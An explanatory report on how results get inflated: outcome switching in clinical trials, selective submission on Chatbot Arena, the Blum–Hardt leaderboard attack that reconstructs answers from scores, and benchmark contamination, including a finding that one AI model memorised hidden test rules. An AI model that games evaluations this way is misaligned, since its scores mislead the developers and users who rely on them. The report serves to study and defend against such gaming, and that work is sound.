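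Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the decline. The later trials didn't use tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. But ordinary heart care has improved, so a new treatment can add less benefit. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain part of the decline, and they don't claim that registration caused it.

Another possible explanation is that the later trials had harder targets. By a rough count of the listed trials, 16 of the 30 earlier ones had a surrogate endpoint such as blood pressure or artery width as the main outcome, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. But this can't account for most of the decline. Among trials whose main outcome was a clinical event, such as a death or a stroke, the number that found a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

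A bigger problem for the registration theory is that funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened. Registration can't have determined what those researchers set out to measure, although it may have stopped them from changing it at the end. Benefits also became rarer in trials whose main outcome was death from any cause, which leaves an analyst little room for interpretation. Three of the 5 earlier trials with that outcome found a benefit, compared with none of the 4 later ones. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that the treatments or the patients' other care had changed as well.

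*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials. Of these, 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome, so the 8% figure is not typical of large trials.

### The pattern of p-values

Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, used the registry to look for manipulation in a much larger sample. They collected 12,621 p-values for the main outcomes of 4,977 drug trials and converted each into a *z-score*, the number of standard errors between the result and zero. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a z-score of 1.96. If researchers were manipulating results that narrowly missed significance to make them significant, there should be a spike in z-scores just above 1.96.

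Earlier studies had found such spikes in academic journals, but Adda and colleagues found none in the registry. They had first removed the trials of Colgate-Palmolive, which had entered 137 of its 150 p-values as exactly 0.05, apparently by mistake. Those entries alone would have produced a large spike.

The result counts against widespread nudging, in which people adjust an analysis until it just passes and then stop, but not against outcome switching. Of the two practices, only nudging produces a spike just above 1.96. An analyst who reports the best of ten outcomes will get z-scores spread smoothly on both sides of that threshold. Spikes in journals may also arise partly because editors prefer significant results. Head, Holman and colleagues (2015), in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, searched the text of published papers and concluded that p-hacking was widespread,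 but that its effect seemed weak relative to the real effects under study.

*Phase III* trials test a drug on more patients than *phase II* trials and largely determine whether regulators approve it. In phase III trials by smaller companies, Adda and colleagues did find that the frequency of results jumped at the significance threshold of 1.96 and stayed high beyond it. The lasting jump suggests that sponsors withheld some non-significant results rather than adjusting them to reach significance. Secondary outcomes, on which less depends, showed no such jump.

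The share of significant results in company-sponsored trials also rose from 45.7% in phase II to 70.6% in phase III, while for universities, government agencies and other non-commercial sponsors it was about 35% in both phases. Companies abandon drugs that do badly in phase II, so the drugs that reach phase III should be better on average, which may explain the rise without any gaming.

To find out how much this *selective continuation* explains, Adda and colleagues matched phase II trials with later phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated each phase II trial's chance of leading to phase III from its z-score and other features, then weighted its result by that chance. The weighted results show what phase III would look like if the drugs that continued had the same results as in phase II.

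Selective continuation explained about half of the rise overall. For the ten largest companies, it explained 18.5 of the 21.9 percentage points, and the remainder was small enough to be due to chance. For smaller companies, which were less selective about which drugs they took forward, it explained only 7.4 of 25.8 points. The difference between large and small companies remained when the researchers tried 56 definitions of a large company.

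The other 18.4 points are not a reliable measure of cheating by small companies, because the calculation assumes that a drug's expected z-score is the same in phase III as in a similar phase II trial. Phase III trials are usually larger, and four times as many patients will double the expected z-score of a drug that works. But some drugs went forward because they were lucky in phase II, and these should do worse in phase III. It isn't clear how far the two errors cancel out, or whether they differ between large and small companies.

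### Comparing papers with their plans

A more direct approach is to compare what researchers said they would measure with what they published. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* lists the ways researchers can switch outcomes. They can omit the registered main outcome, demote it to a secondary one, promote a secondary outcome in its place, introduce a new one, or change when they measure the outcome.

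Jay Siegel, a scientist at the FDA, warned in 1990 that readers could not detect such changes. According to Rod Tucker, who reviewed the subject for clinicians, a team at Oxford confirmed the suspicion in 2004 when it obtained the protocols of 102 trials and found that 62% had changed, introduced or omitted at least one main outcome.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tried to correct the record as each paper came out. They checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They looked for the outcomes set before each trial began, first in the protocol and, failing that, in the registry. This took one to seven hours per trial. They applied the CONSORT reporting guidelines, which permit changes to outcomes if the paper declares and explains them, so they counted declared changes as correct.

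Undeclared discrepancies appeared in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). These ranged from trivial to serious, since the trials had an average of 12 secondary outcomes and omitting one was enough to count. The papers reported the main outcomes more reliably, with 76% reported correctly, though 13 trials (19%) omitted at least one. Papers also added an average of 5.4 outcomes without saying they were new.

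The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

| Journal | Trials checked | Main outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

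CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsing its guidelines, but the *New England Journal* replied that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". Both the *New England Journal* and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the new outcomes their papers added. *JAMA* considered registry inaccuracies a matter for the people who run the registries. The *New England Journal* said any interested reader could compare the documents. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print the letters, and its editors never gave a view of their own. The *BMJ* put its letters online and formally corrected one paper.

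The editors of *Annals* objected at the greatest length, writing that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship" and that plans can turn out to be wrong. Plans can be wrong, but the paper should then declare the change. The editors also preferred protocols to registry entries because they considered the entries outdated and vague. However, none of the journal's five trials had a public protocol from before the trial started. When the team asked for one of these protocols, the company behind the trial said it was confidential.

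Goldacre and colleagues took part in this dispute, so their account of who was right calls for some caution. But they published their working for every trial and acknowledge two coding errors among 756 discrepancies. The *New England Journal* sent journalists a list of alleged errors, which the team rejected item by item.

COMPare didn't test whether the switches made results look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review that included eight studies of this question, in which switching favoured significant results in half the trials. In a later study of 755 cancer trials, 145 had changed the main outcome, and 102 of those didn't disclose the change in the paper. Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, reports that 61% of the trials with a change favoured the drug, compared with 51% of the others.

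A gap of 10 points is consistent with researchers switching to outcomes that gave good results, but it has other possible causes. Christopher Booth, a cancer specialist, told Clinical Trials Arena that the most common change in cancer trials is from overall survival to the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. Tumours usually grow before patients die, so the new outcome provides more events and a better chance of a significant result, even if the researchers switched without looking at any data. Booth also considers this change the most troubling, because the new outcome is often a poor guide to survival.

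### Where registration fails

Many researchers still register trials late or not at all. In *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, Cristea, Naudet and colleagues examined a random sample of 130 trials published in 2024. Researchers had registered only 69 (53%) before the trial started or within 30 days afterwards. In 24 of those 69, the published main outcome differed substantially from the registered one. Only 37 of the 130 trials (28%) met that deadline and reported the main outcome without a substantive discrepancy.

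Another 27 trials were registered late. The median delay was 632 days, by which time the researchers might already have seen results. A late entry can name the outcome that gave a favourable result and still look like a plan to anyone who doesn't check the date. Journals often don't check it. Of the 60 trials without advance registration, 24 appeared in journals whose instructions required it.

A vague registry entry leaves the analyst almost as free as no entry. "Depression at follow-up" could refer to any of three scales, expressed as a final score, a change or a share of responders, at four, eight or twelve weeks. All 27 combinations would be consistent with the entry. *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions* examined studies that compare treatments without randomising patients, and found that only 30 of 124 had specified all four elements of the main outcome, though randomised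 trials may do better.

Checking registry entries by hand is slow, so Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues, in *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, used GPT-4o to compare the first and last entries of 27,227 drug trials that started between 2008 and 2022. The model flagged a meaningful change to the main outcome after the trial had started in 40.7% of them. The rate was higher with industry funding (47.7%) than without (32.9%), and it fell over time. Most of the flagged trials had a modified outcome rather than an added or removed one, and the model agreed with human reviewers least on modifications. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.67 for modifications and 0.88 for additions.

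Forbes, Lackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, checked 54 trials by hand. In 26 of them (48%), the researchers had changed the main outcome in a way likely to affect how people interpret the trial. In 50 of the 51 trials with any substantive change, the researchers recorded it after they had finished collecting the main data or after publication. In about 90% of the 51, they did not acknowledge a change in either the registry or the paper.

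However, the date on a registry entry is not necessarily the date of the decision. Researchers had posted results for all 54 trials and may have tidied up the entries at the same time. The most common change was a clarification or a more specific definition. The two reviewers disagreed about how serious the changes were in about a quarter of the trials. Industry-funded trials were less likely to have serious changes, whereas Bulovic and colleagues found that they were more likely to have changes of any kind. This may be because companies update their entries more diligently, which would produce more recorded changes without more switching.

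### Legitimate changes

Some changes to a trial are unavoidable. Mott, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials*, reviewed 100 publicly funded British trials and counted 846 changes of method, 190 of them to outcomes. The trial researchers gave reasons for only about a quarter of the changes. Their reasons included advice from an oversight committee, the Covid pandemic, new clinical guidance and feedback from participating hospitals. The registry recorded only 63 of the 190 changes to outcomes, so an auditor who relied on it would find discrepancies even in trials whose researchers had declared the change elsewhere.

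Changing a trial's outcome measure doesn't raise the false-positive rate if the researchers can't know which outcome favours the treatment. Suppose that halfway through the tablet trial, far fewer patients across both groups combined have recovered than the researchers expected. They might replace the share who recover with the average depression score, which can detect smaller improvements. They can't tell from the combined figure which group is doing better, so the change gives the tablet no advantage. The same change would be outcome switching if they had already compared the groups. Readers can see that it was legitimate if the paper declares it and gives a date before unblinding.

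Booth would involve the trial's data monitoring committee in such decisions. But these committees often see the results for each group, and a member who has seen them shouldn't help choose a new outcome. An open-label trial may have no clear moment before unblinding, since the doctors can see how patients on each treatment are doing. An FDA spokesperson told Clinical Trials Arena that the agency sometimes rejects changes made during a trial.

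### Binding the analyst and hiding the draw

A published plan makes it harder for analysts to game a trial, even though it tells everyone in advance how the researchers will score it. Without a plan, an analyst can choose the scoring rule after seeing which one the data satisfy. Publishing the rule means that he can't change it without being caught, provided that somebody checks. Knowing the rule in advance can increase gaming by other people, such as raters who know the score that a patient needs for entry.

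The recruiter can't alter the allocation list, but she can still decide whom to enrol and when, so fixing the list in advance doesn't constrain her. Publishing it would let her choose which patients get each treatment. Trial organisers therefore have to publish the main outcome but hide the allocations, even though they settle both before the first patient arrives.

Publishing the choice of outcome in advance doesn't stop people from gaming it. A sponsor can choose a surrogate that the drug is likely to improve, or a weak comparison treatment. A rater who knows that only the week-eight score counts, and has guessed which patients are on the drug, can score them generously that week. Researchers could reduce the risk of biased rating by depositing a dated plan that stays sealed until the last measurement. This would commit the analyst as firmly as a published plan, without revealing to the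 rater which visit counts. The sponsor could still choose a favourable outcome or comparison when writing the plan.

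## Repeated submissions to one test set

Keeping test questions secret does not fully protect them, because every score the organiser returns reveals a little about the answers. Suppose an organiser holds 500 questions on a private server and tells developers only what percentage their models got right. If a developer submits one model once, the percentage is a fair estimate of how it will do on similar questions. If he submits 27 versions and announces only the best score, he has the same kind of advantage as an analyst who reports the best of ten trial outcomes. He can gain far more by using each score to decide what to submit next. The resulting rise in score is called *adaptive overfitting*.

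### The best of 27

If 27 versions of a model are equally good, their scores differ only by chance. The errors in these scores roughly follow a bell curve, and the highest of *N* independent errors is on average 0.56 standard errors above zero for *N* = 2, 1.54 for *N* = 10, 2.0 for *N* = 27 and 2.25 for *N* = 50. This average is at most √(2 ln *N*), so it grows slowly, reaching only about 3.2 for *N* = 1,000.

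If a model would get 80% of all such questions right, its score on a 500-question test has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. The best of 27 equally good versions should therefore score about 83.6%, and a developer who submitted only one such version would seem well behind.

That figure assumes that chance affects each version's score independently. On a fixed test, similar models tend to get the same questions right, so chance tends to raise or lower their scores together. If, for every pair of the 27 versions, one was right and the other wrong on only 8% of the questions, the chance errors in their scores would have a correlation of 0.75, and the expected gain from picking the best would halve to 1.8 points.

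### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website, launched in 2023, where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength π and sets the probability that model *i* beats model *j* at πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes.

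Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies tested many unreleased model variants on the site and published only the scores they chose. Between January and March 2025, they counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. They found none from academic labs. According to the paper's conference abstract, the company with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

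To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different labels. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped. But a developer who publishes the better of two scores benefits from that noise. Each copy's score had a standard error of about 11 points, so two copies should differ by about 12 points on average, and the better score should be about 6 points too high. The 17-point gap is therefore unremarkable, yet four competitors scored between the two copies.

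The two sides disagree much more about how large the advantage becomes with more variants. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replies that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimates the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

A rough calculation supports LMArena on how much luck can raise the best score. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants should score about 14 points too high. The best of 27 should score about 13 points too high, or about 21 if each variant has as few votes as Cohere's copies seem to have had. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about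 27 points. That is far more than voting noise can produce, so most of the spread would have to come from real differences in how much voters liked the variants.

If the variants differ in quality, picking the top scorer selects for quality as well as luck. If their scores had a total standard deviation of 27 points and voting noise had one of 10, about 86% of the winner's lead would be real. LMArena makes this point in its defence, arguing that a good benchmark should help people find their best model. But the leaderboard still doesn't compare companies fairly, because a company that submits 27 times is judged on its best attempt while one that submits once is judged on an average attempt.

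A real lead with voters may also be weak evidence about the product the public receives. In April 2025 LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. In the same statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena promised to add the version that people could download.

### The 112% gain

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports a widely quoted gain of 112%, which came from training on Arena data rather than from choosing the best of several variants. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on data of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from the Arena. They compared each copy with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from the site. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons respectively, and 49.9 is 112% more than 23.5.

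The experiment shows the value of having data from the site. Scores on MMLU, a separate test of general knowledge, showed no such improvement, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena adds that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment did not measure how human voters would respond. Singh and colleagues reply by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena rankings. Like the correlation between premature heartbeats and death, this leaves open whether training that raises the ArenaHard score also makes voters prefer the model's answers.

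Private testing makes it easier to get the data, because the site sends users' questions to every variant. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of the site's questions they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

### What the platform has changed

LMArena rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could test models privately if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine pre-release models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It still announced changes. The main one, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), came on 18 September 2025. When a company releases a model it has tested anonymously, the site marks the score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model.

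New votes are a good remedy when a variant looked best because of lucky votes, since that luck doesn't carry over. If the site pools 3,000 old votes with 3,000 new ones, an 11-point inflation falls to about 5.5 points, and using only the new votes would remove it. An organiser with a fixed set of questions can't correct for luck this way, because rerunning the same model on the same questions mostly repeats the same luck.

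The site has also dealt with the problem exposed by the Llama 4 entry. LMArena's September 2025 policy had no provision for listing a model before its public release. By the following spring, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed such listings only if the developer confirmed in writing that the tested model was identical to the one it would release. The site removes any model that turns out to differ.

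Arena has not adopted the two recommendations from Singh and colleagues that bear most directly on selection: a published limit on private variants, for example three at a time per company, and permanent publication of every score. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test as many variants as the system has capacity for. Developers receive the results privately and can withdraw a variant before the test finishes. Pre-release testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 such tests, alongside about 400 public models.

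### Building an answer sheet from scores

Choosing the best of many attempts discards most of the information in the scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that uses more of it and requires no knowledge of the subject. In a slightly stronger version, an attacker facing 10,000 yes-or-no questions submits 400 sheets of random answers. About half will score above 50%. The attacker keeps those sheets and reverses every answer on the others, so that a score of 49.6%, for example, becomes 50.4%. The attacker then submits the majority answer to each question across the 400 sheets, which will score about 56%.

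The number of right answers on a random sheet averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of √10,000/2 = 50. On a bell curve, the average distance from the centre is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations, which is 40 questions here. After the reversals, a sheet therefore has an average of 5,040 right answers, and each answer is right with probability 0.504.

That advantage is tiny, but a majority vote across 400 sheets decides each answer. The expected number of correct votes is 400 × 0.504 = 201.6, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority is right if more than 200 votes are correct, and 200 is 0.16 standard deviations below the expected number. On a bell curve, about 56% of outcomes lie above that point.

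In general, with *k* submissions and *n* questions, the attacker's score is approximately

1/2 + (1/π)√(*k*/*n*)

provided that *k* is much smaller than *n*. Blum and Hardt's own version discards the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them, which halves the number of votes and gives about 54.5% in this example. By comparison, the best single sheet out of 400 would score only about 51.5%. The gain from combining sheets grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the gain from picking the best one hardly grows at all.

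The attacker has learned only about these 10,000 answers, not about the subject. Blum and Hardt demonstrated this with a simulated contest modelled on those of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle uses some of the test answers to calculate a public leaderboard during the contest and keeps the rest for the final ranking. In the simulation, the attack's score rose steadily on the 4,000 public answers and stayed at about 50% on the 8,000 others. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but this didn't prevent the attack, which works as long as the rounding error is below about 1/√*n* for *n* public answers, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000.

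A developer who tries 400 small changes to a model and keeps only those that raise the test score is doing something similar to submitting random answers. Few developers would submit random answers, but he may think of these changes as ordinary engineering.

### Revealing less

Blum and Hardt's defence, the *Ladder*, shows a participant a new score only if it beats his previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. With a margin of one percentage point, the displayed score can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions he makes.

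Suppose the attacker's first random sheet scores 50%. To change the display, a later sheet must score above 51%, which is two standard deviations above average and happens about once in 44 attempts. After that, he needs more than 52%, which happens about once in 30,000. In 400 submissions he will probably see one improvement and learn from the others only that they weren't much better. A developer who makes real progress in small steps gets credit only once the steps add up to more than the margin.

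Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows at most like (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), compared with √(*k*/*n*) for an ordinary leaderboard. The Ladder's bound is far smaller when the number of submissions, *k*, is very large, but it is loose for moderate *k*. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log *k*/*n*), which is the inflation from picking the best of *k*. Because an organiser may not know what margin to set, Blum and Hardt devised a version that requires the improvement to exceed its own estimated standard error.

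They tried this version on 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest about photo quality, and the rankings barely changed, which shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest competitors. The trial couldn't show much benefit, because the contest had hardly any overfitting to prevent. The Ladder is weaker against someone with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

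Also in 2015, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the *reusable holdout*, which compares a model's score on the secret data with its score on the training data. If the two are close, the organiser returns the training score, which the developer already knows. If they are far apart, the organiser returns the secret score plus a small random error. Suppose the threshold is 2 points and a model scores 84% on the training data. If it scores 83.5% on the secret data, the organiser returns 84%. If it scores 78%, the organiser returns something like 78.3%, and the developer learns that the model has overfitted.

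The organiser also varies the threshold at random and stops answering after a fixed number of large gaps. The random errors keep any single secret answer from noticeably affecting the replies, which makes it hard to reconstruct the answers from many replies. The method suits a classic dataset split at random into training and test data, but it works less well for a language model because the developer usually has no training score on comparable questions.

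### Rebuilt tests and Kaggle contests

If adaptive overfitting were severe in practice, it should have badly affected the most famous test sets. For years, researchers competed to classify photographs from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, comparing their models on the same test images. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as possible. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that accuracy on the new sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

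Those drops are large, but they don't fit the pattern expected from adaptive overfitting. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, much of the apparent progress would have vanished on the new ones, and the models with the best old scores should have lost their lead. Instead, the new scores rose roughly linearly with the old ones, and the ranking largely held. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a somewhat different, harder sample. The old test greatly overstated how accurate a model would be on new photographs, but it was still a good guide to which model was better.

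In the same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, including Recht, compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle contests for *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The data for both rankings came from the same random split, which avoids the problem of a harder sample. However, Kaggle competitors know that the final ranking will use answers on which they have had no feedback. They have a reason to avoid overfitting to the public leaderboard, because it can lose them the prize. A researcher who publishes a score on a standard benchmark usually faces no such final test. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) shows how a participant can exploit the reported scores, and recommends a separate final test set for every contest.

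### Why practice was milder than theory

Blum and Hardt suggest that honest researchers behave as if they were using the Ladder. Such researchers look at a new score mainly to see whether it is clearly better than their previous best, and ignore small differences. Ignoring these differences would discard most of the information the attack needs.

The worst possible inflation also depends on how many answers each question allows. The attack above relies on yes-or-no questions, where reversing a wrong answer gives the right one. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so knowing that one label is wrong leaves 999 others. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that with *m* categories the worst possible inflation is at most about the larger of √(*k*/(*mn*)) and *k*/*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors. The square-root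 term is about 22 times smaller for 1,000 categories than for two. The other term doesn't depend on the number of categories, so having more categories helps less when there are many submissions.

Competing models also make similar mistakes. As in the example of the 27 versions, shared luck cancels out when models are compared, which leaves less luck to select for. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites a 2019 paper on this effect, *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, by Horia Mania and colleagues.

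Another explanation concerns how much information a developer has taken from the test. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a proposal by Arora and Zhang to imagine describing a model to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. The fewer bits the description needs, the less the model can have overfitted. If it needs 100 bits, the developer has in effect chosen one of 2^100 models. On a test of 50,000 images, luck is very unlikely to raise the score of even the best of these by more than 3 percentage points. The random-answer attack needs 400 bits, one for each sheet, to record whether the attacker reversed it. On 10,000 questions, the same argument gives a limit of about 12 points, well above the attack's 6.

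None of these explanations guarantees that language models will overfit their test sets as little as image classifiers did. ImageNet researchers usually reported results on 50,000 images, where a model with 75% accuracy has a standard error of 0.2 points. On the 500-question test above, the standard error was nine times as large. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* describes it as common practice to choose a model's settings by their test scores. Developers can now also give this work to AI agents, the subject of *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, and an agent can run hundreds of experiments and check the score each time.

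The Arena experiments from 2025 are direct evidence that selection can move a language model up a ranking, but they tested choosing the better of two, not a long series of adaptive choices. Rebuilding a test would be less conclusive for language models than it was for ImageNet, because scores could fall on the new questions if the old ones were in the models' training data, even if repeated submissions had no effect.

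### Which questionable practices are selection

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 ways a reported result can mislead. Ten of them, such as hiding the training data, mainly prevent outsiders from checking the work. The table sorts examples of the other 34 by whether the developer chooses something after seeing the scores. The rows come from the paper, and the division into columns is this report's own.

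| Family | Selection after seeing scores | Other practices |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Tuning settings further after a test; reusing designs that others tuned on the same test | Training on test questions or paraphrases of them; putting answers in the prompt; stealing the test |
| Cherrypicking | Keeping the best random seed, prompt, scoring program or subset of questions | Tuning rival models less carefully; comparing with weak rivals |
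| Misreporting | Running many significance tests without correction; leaving out bad results | Inventing results; understating a model's size; claiming general ability from a narrow test |
| Amplifiers | None | Using a test known to be full of errors; building a human's solution into the system |

Some of these choices have large effects. Leech and colleagues report that one Llama model scored about 30% lower on MMLU with one scoring program than with two others, because of subtle differences in how the questions were formatted. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, scores from ten runs of the same model can differ by as much as 10%. If that means 10 percentage points, a developer who reports the best of the ten gains about 5 points over the average. Leech and colleagues' catalogue shows that such things happen, but they acknowledge that it doesn't estimate how often.

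Selection is easier to correct than most of the other practices. If a developer reports that he tried 27 equally promising prompts and how much their scores varied, a reader can use the expected maximum to estimate how much selection inflated the best score. No similar calculation works for a model that has memorised the questions, because the inflation depends on how many it has seen and how well it has memorised them.

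## Test questions in the training data

A model that saw a test question during training may answer it from memory, and how much this inflates its score depends on how good it already was. Suppose the model would get a share *p* of the questions right without having seen any of them, a share *f* of the questions leaked into its training data, and it remembers the answers to a share *r* of those. Memory helps only with questions the model would otherwise get wrong. If easy and hard questions leak equally, its expected score is

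*p* + *fr*(1 − *p*)

If half the test questions leaked and a model remembers the answers to half of those, a true score of 40% rises to 55%, while a true score of 95% rises to about 96%. A leak that reaches every model equally therefore raises weak models' scores the most and makes the gap between weak and strong models look smaller than it is.

### From a leaked answer to ordinary practice

GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021, includes one about James, who writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year, which is 624. The worst kind of contamination is a copy of this problem in the training data together with its answer. A copy without the answer helps less, though the model may still benefit from having seen the wording. A paraphrase or translation with the answer can help almost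 as much as the original. If the training data contains thousands of other word problems but not this one, that is practice and not, strictly speaking, contamination, because no test item has leaked.

The first three can happen by accident, because people post benchmarks, solutions and translations on the web. A developer can also add test questions on purpose, and the training data would look the same. Practice usually requires someone to decide to include exam-style material or to pick the training data that gives the best benchmark results.

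Leaked test questions reveal which questions were chosen, but someone can practise for a test knowing only how its questions are chosen. If the leak was accidental, nobody acted on a prediction, so it isn't gaming, but the score is just as misleading.

### Searching the training data

The simplest check is to search the training data for the test questions. The developer breaks each question into overlapping runs of several words, looks for the same runs in the training text, and removes whatever matches. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a small language model, uses runs of five words and gives rare words more weight, because a phrase like "how many pages does he" would match unrelated text. It also checks whether the answers match.

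This misses paraphrases and translations. To catch them, developers convert each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then look for close matches. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. It is hard to tell whether a similar task is a disguised copy or just another task on the same subject.

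Outsiders can rarely check for test questions in the training data, because most developers don't publish it. Finding a match also doesn't show that the leak raised the model's score. When the IronLLM team removed the flagged questions, the model's scores on most of the tests barely changed.

### Asking for the rest of the question

A researcher without access to the training data can still test whether a model has memorised a question. One test gives the model the first half of the question and checks whether it produces the second half word for word, but a fluent model may complete a predictable question it has not seen. A better test hides one of the *wrong* options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. A model can work out the right answer to an unseen chemistry question, but not which wrong answers the examiner chose.

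*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could predict missing options in test questions. The models did so much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still predicted some of the new options correctly, possibly because the options followed a pattern, so a correct prediction isn't proof that a question leaked into the training data.

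*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) used a stricter method, which shows the model no part of the question it may have memorised. The researchers gave a few solved examples and one test question to four *base models*, which have learned to continue text but not yet to hold a conversation. They let each model keep writing after it had answered, and some wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. After one programming problem, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced the next four in order, including the misspelling "examble".

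ERNIE reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K. A base model from DeepSeek reproduced 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K. ERNIE's results are hard to explain unless the tests were in its training data, but they don't show whether anyone put them there deliberately.

The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every question a model had reproduced as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The lower score understates ERNIE's ability, since it could presumably have solved many of those questions anyway. The published figures imply that it got about 92% of the GSM8K questions it reproduced right, and about 86% of the others. On HumanEval it solved all six of the problems it didn't reproduce. These results are only weak evidence that memory added little, because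 the questions it didn't reproduce may have been in the training data too. A model can learn from a question without being able to recite it, so this method can confirm a leak but can't rule one out.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also found signs that finished models remember hidden scoring rules. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't specify the range of each voice. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. While working normally, it stated such rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge made these counts, and a model might guess some of the rules from convention. However, an earlier report by Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 kept following such rules after someone had edited the task to contradict them, which is harder to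 explain as guessing.

### Before and after the cut-off

A model's *training cut-off* is the date of the latest text in its training data. Questions written later can't have leaked into that data, so researchers can compare the model's accuracy on questions from before and after the cut-off. A sudden drop suggests that the model memorised some of the older questions.

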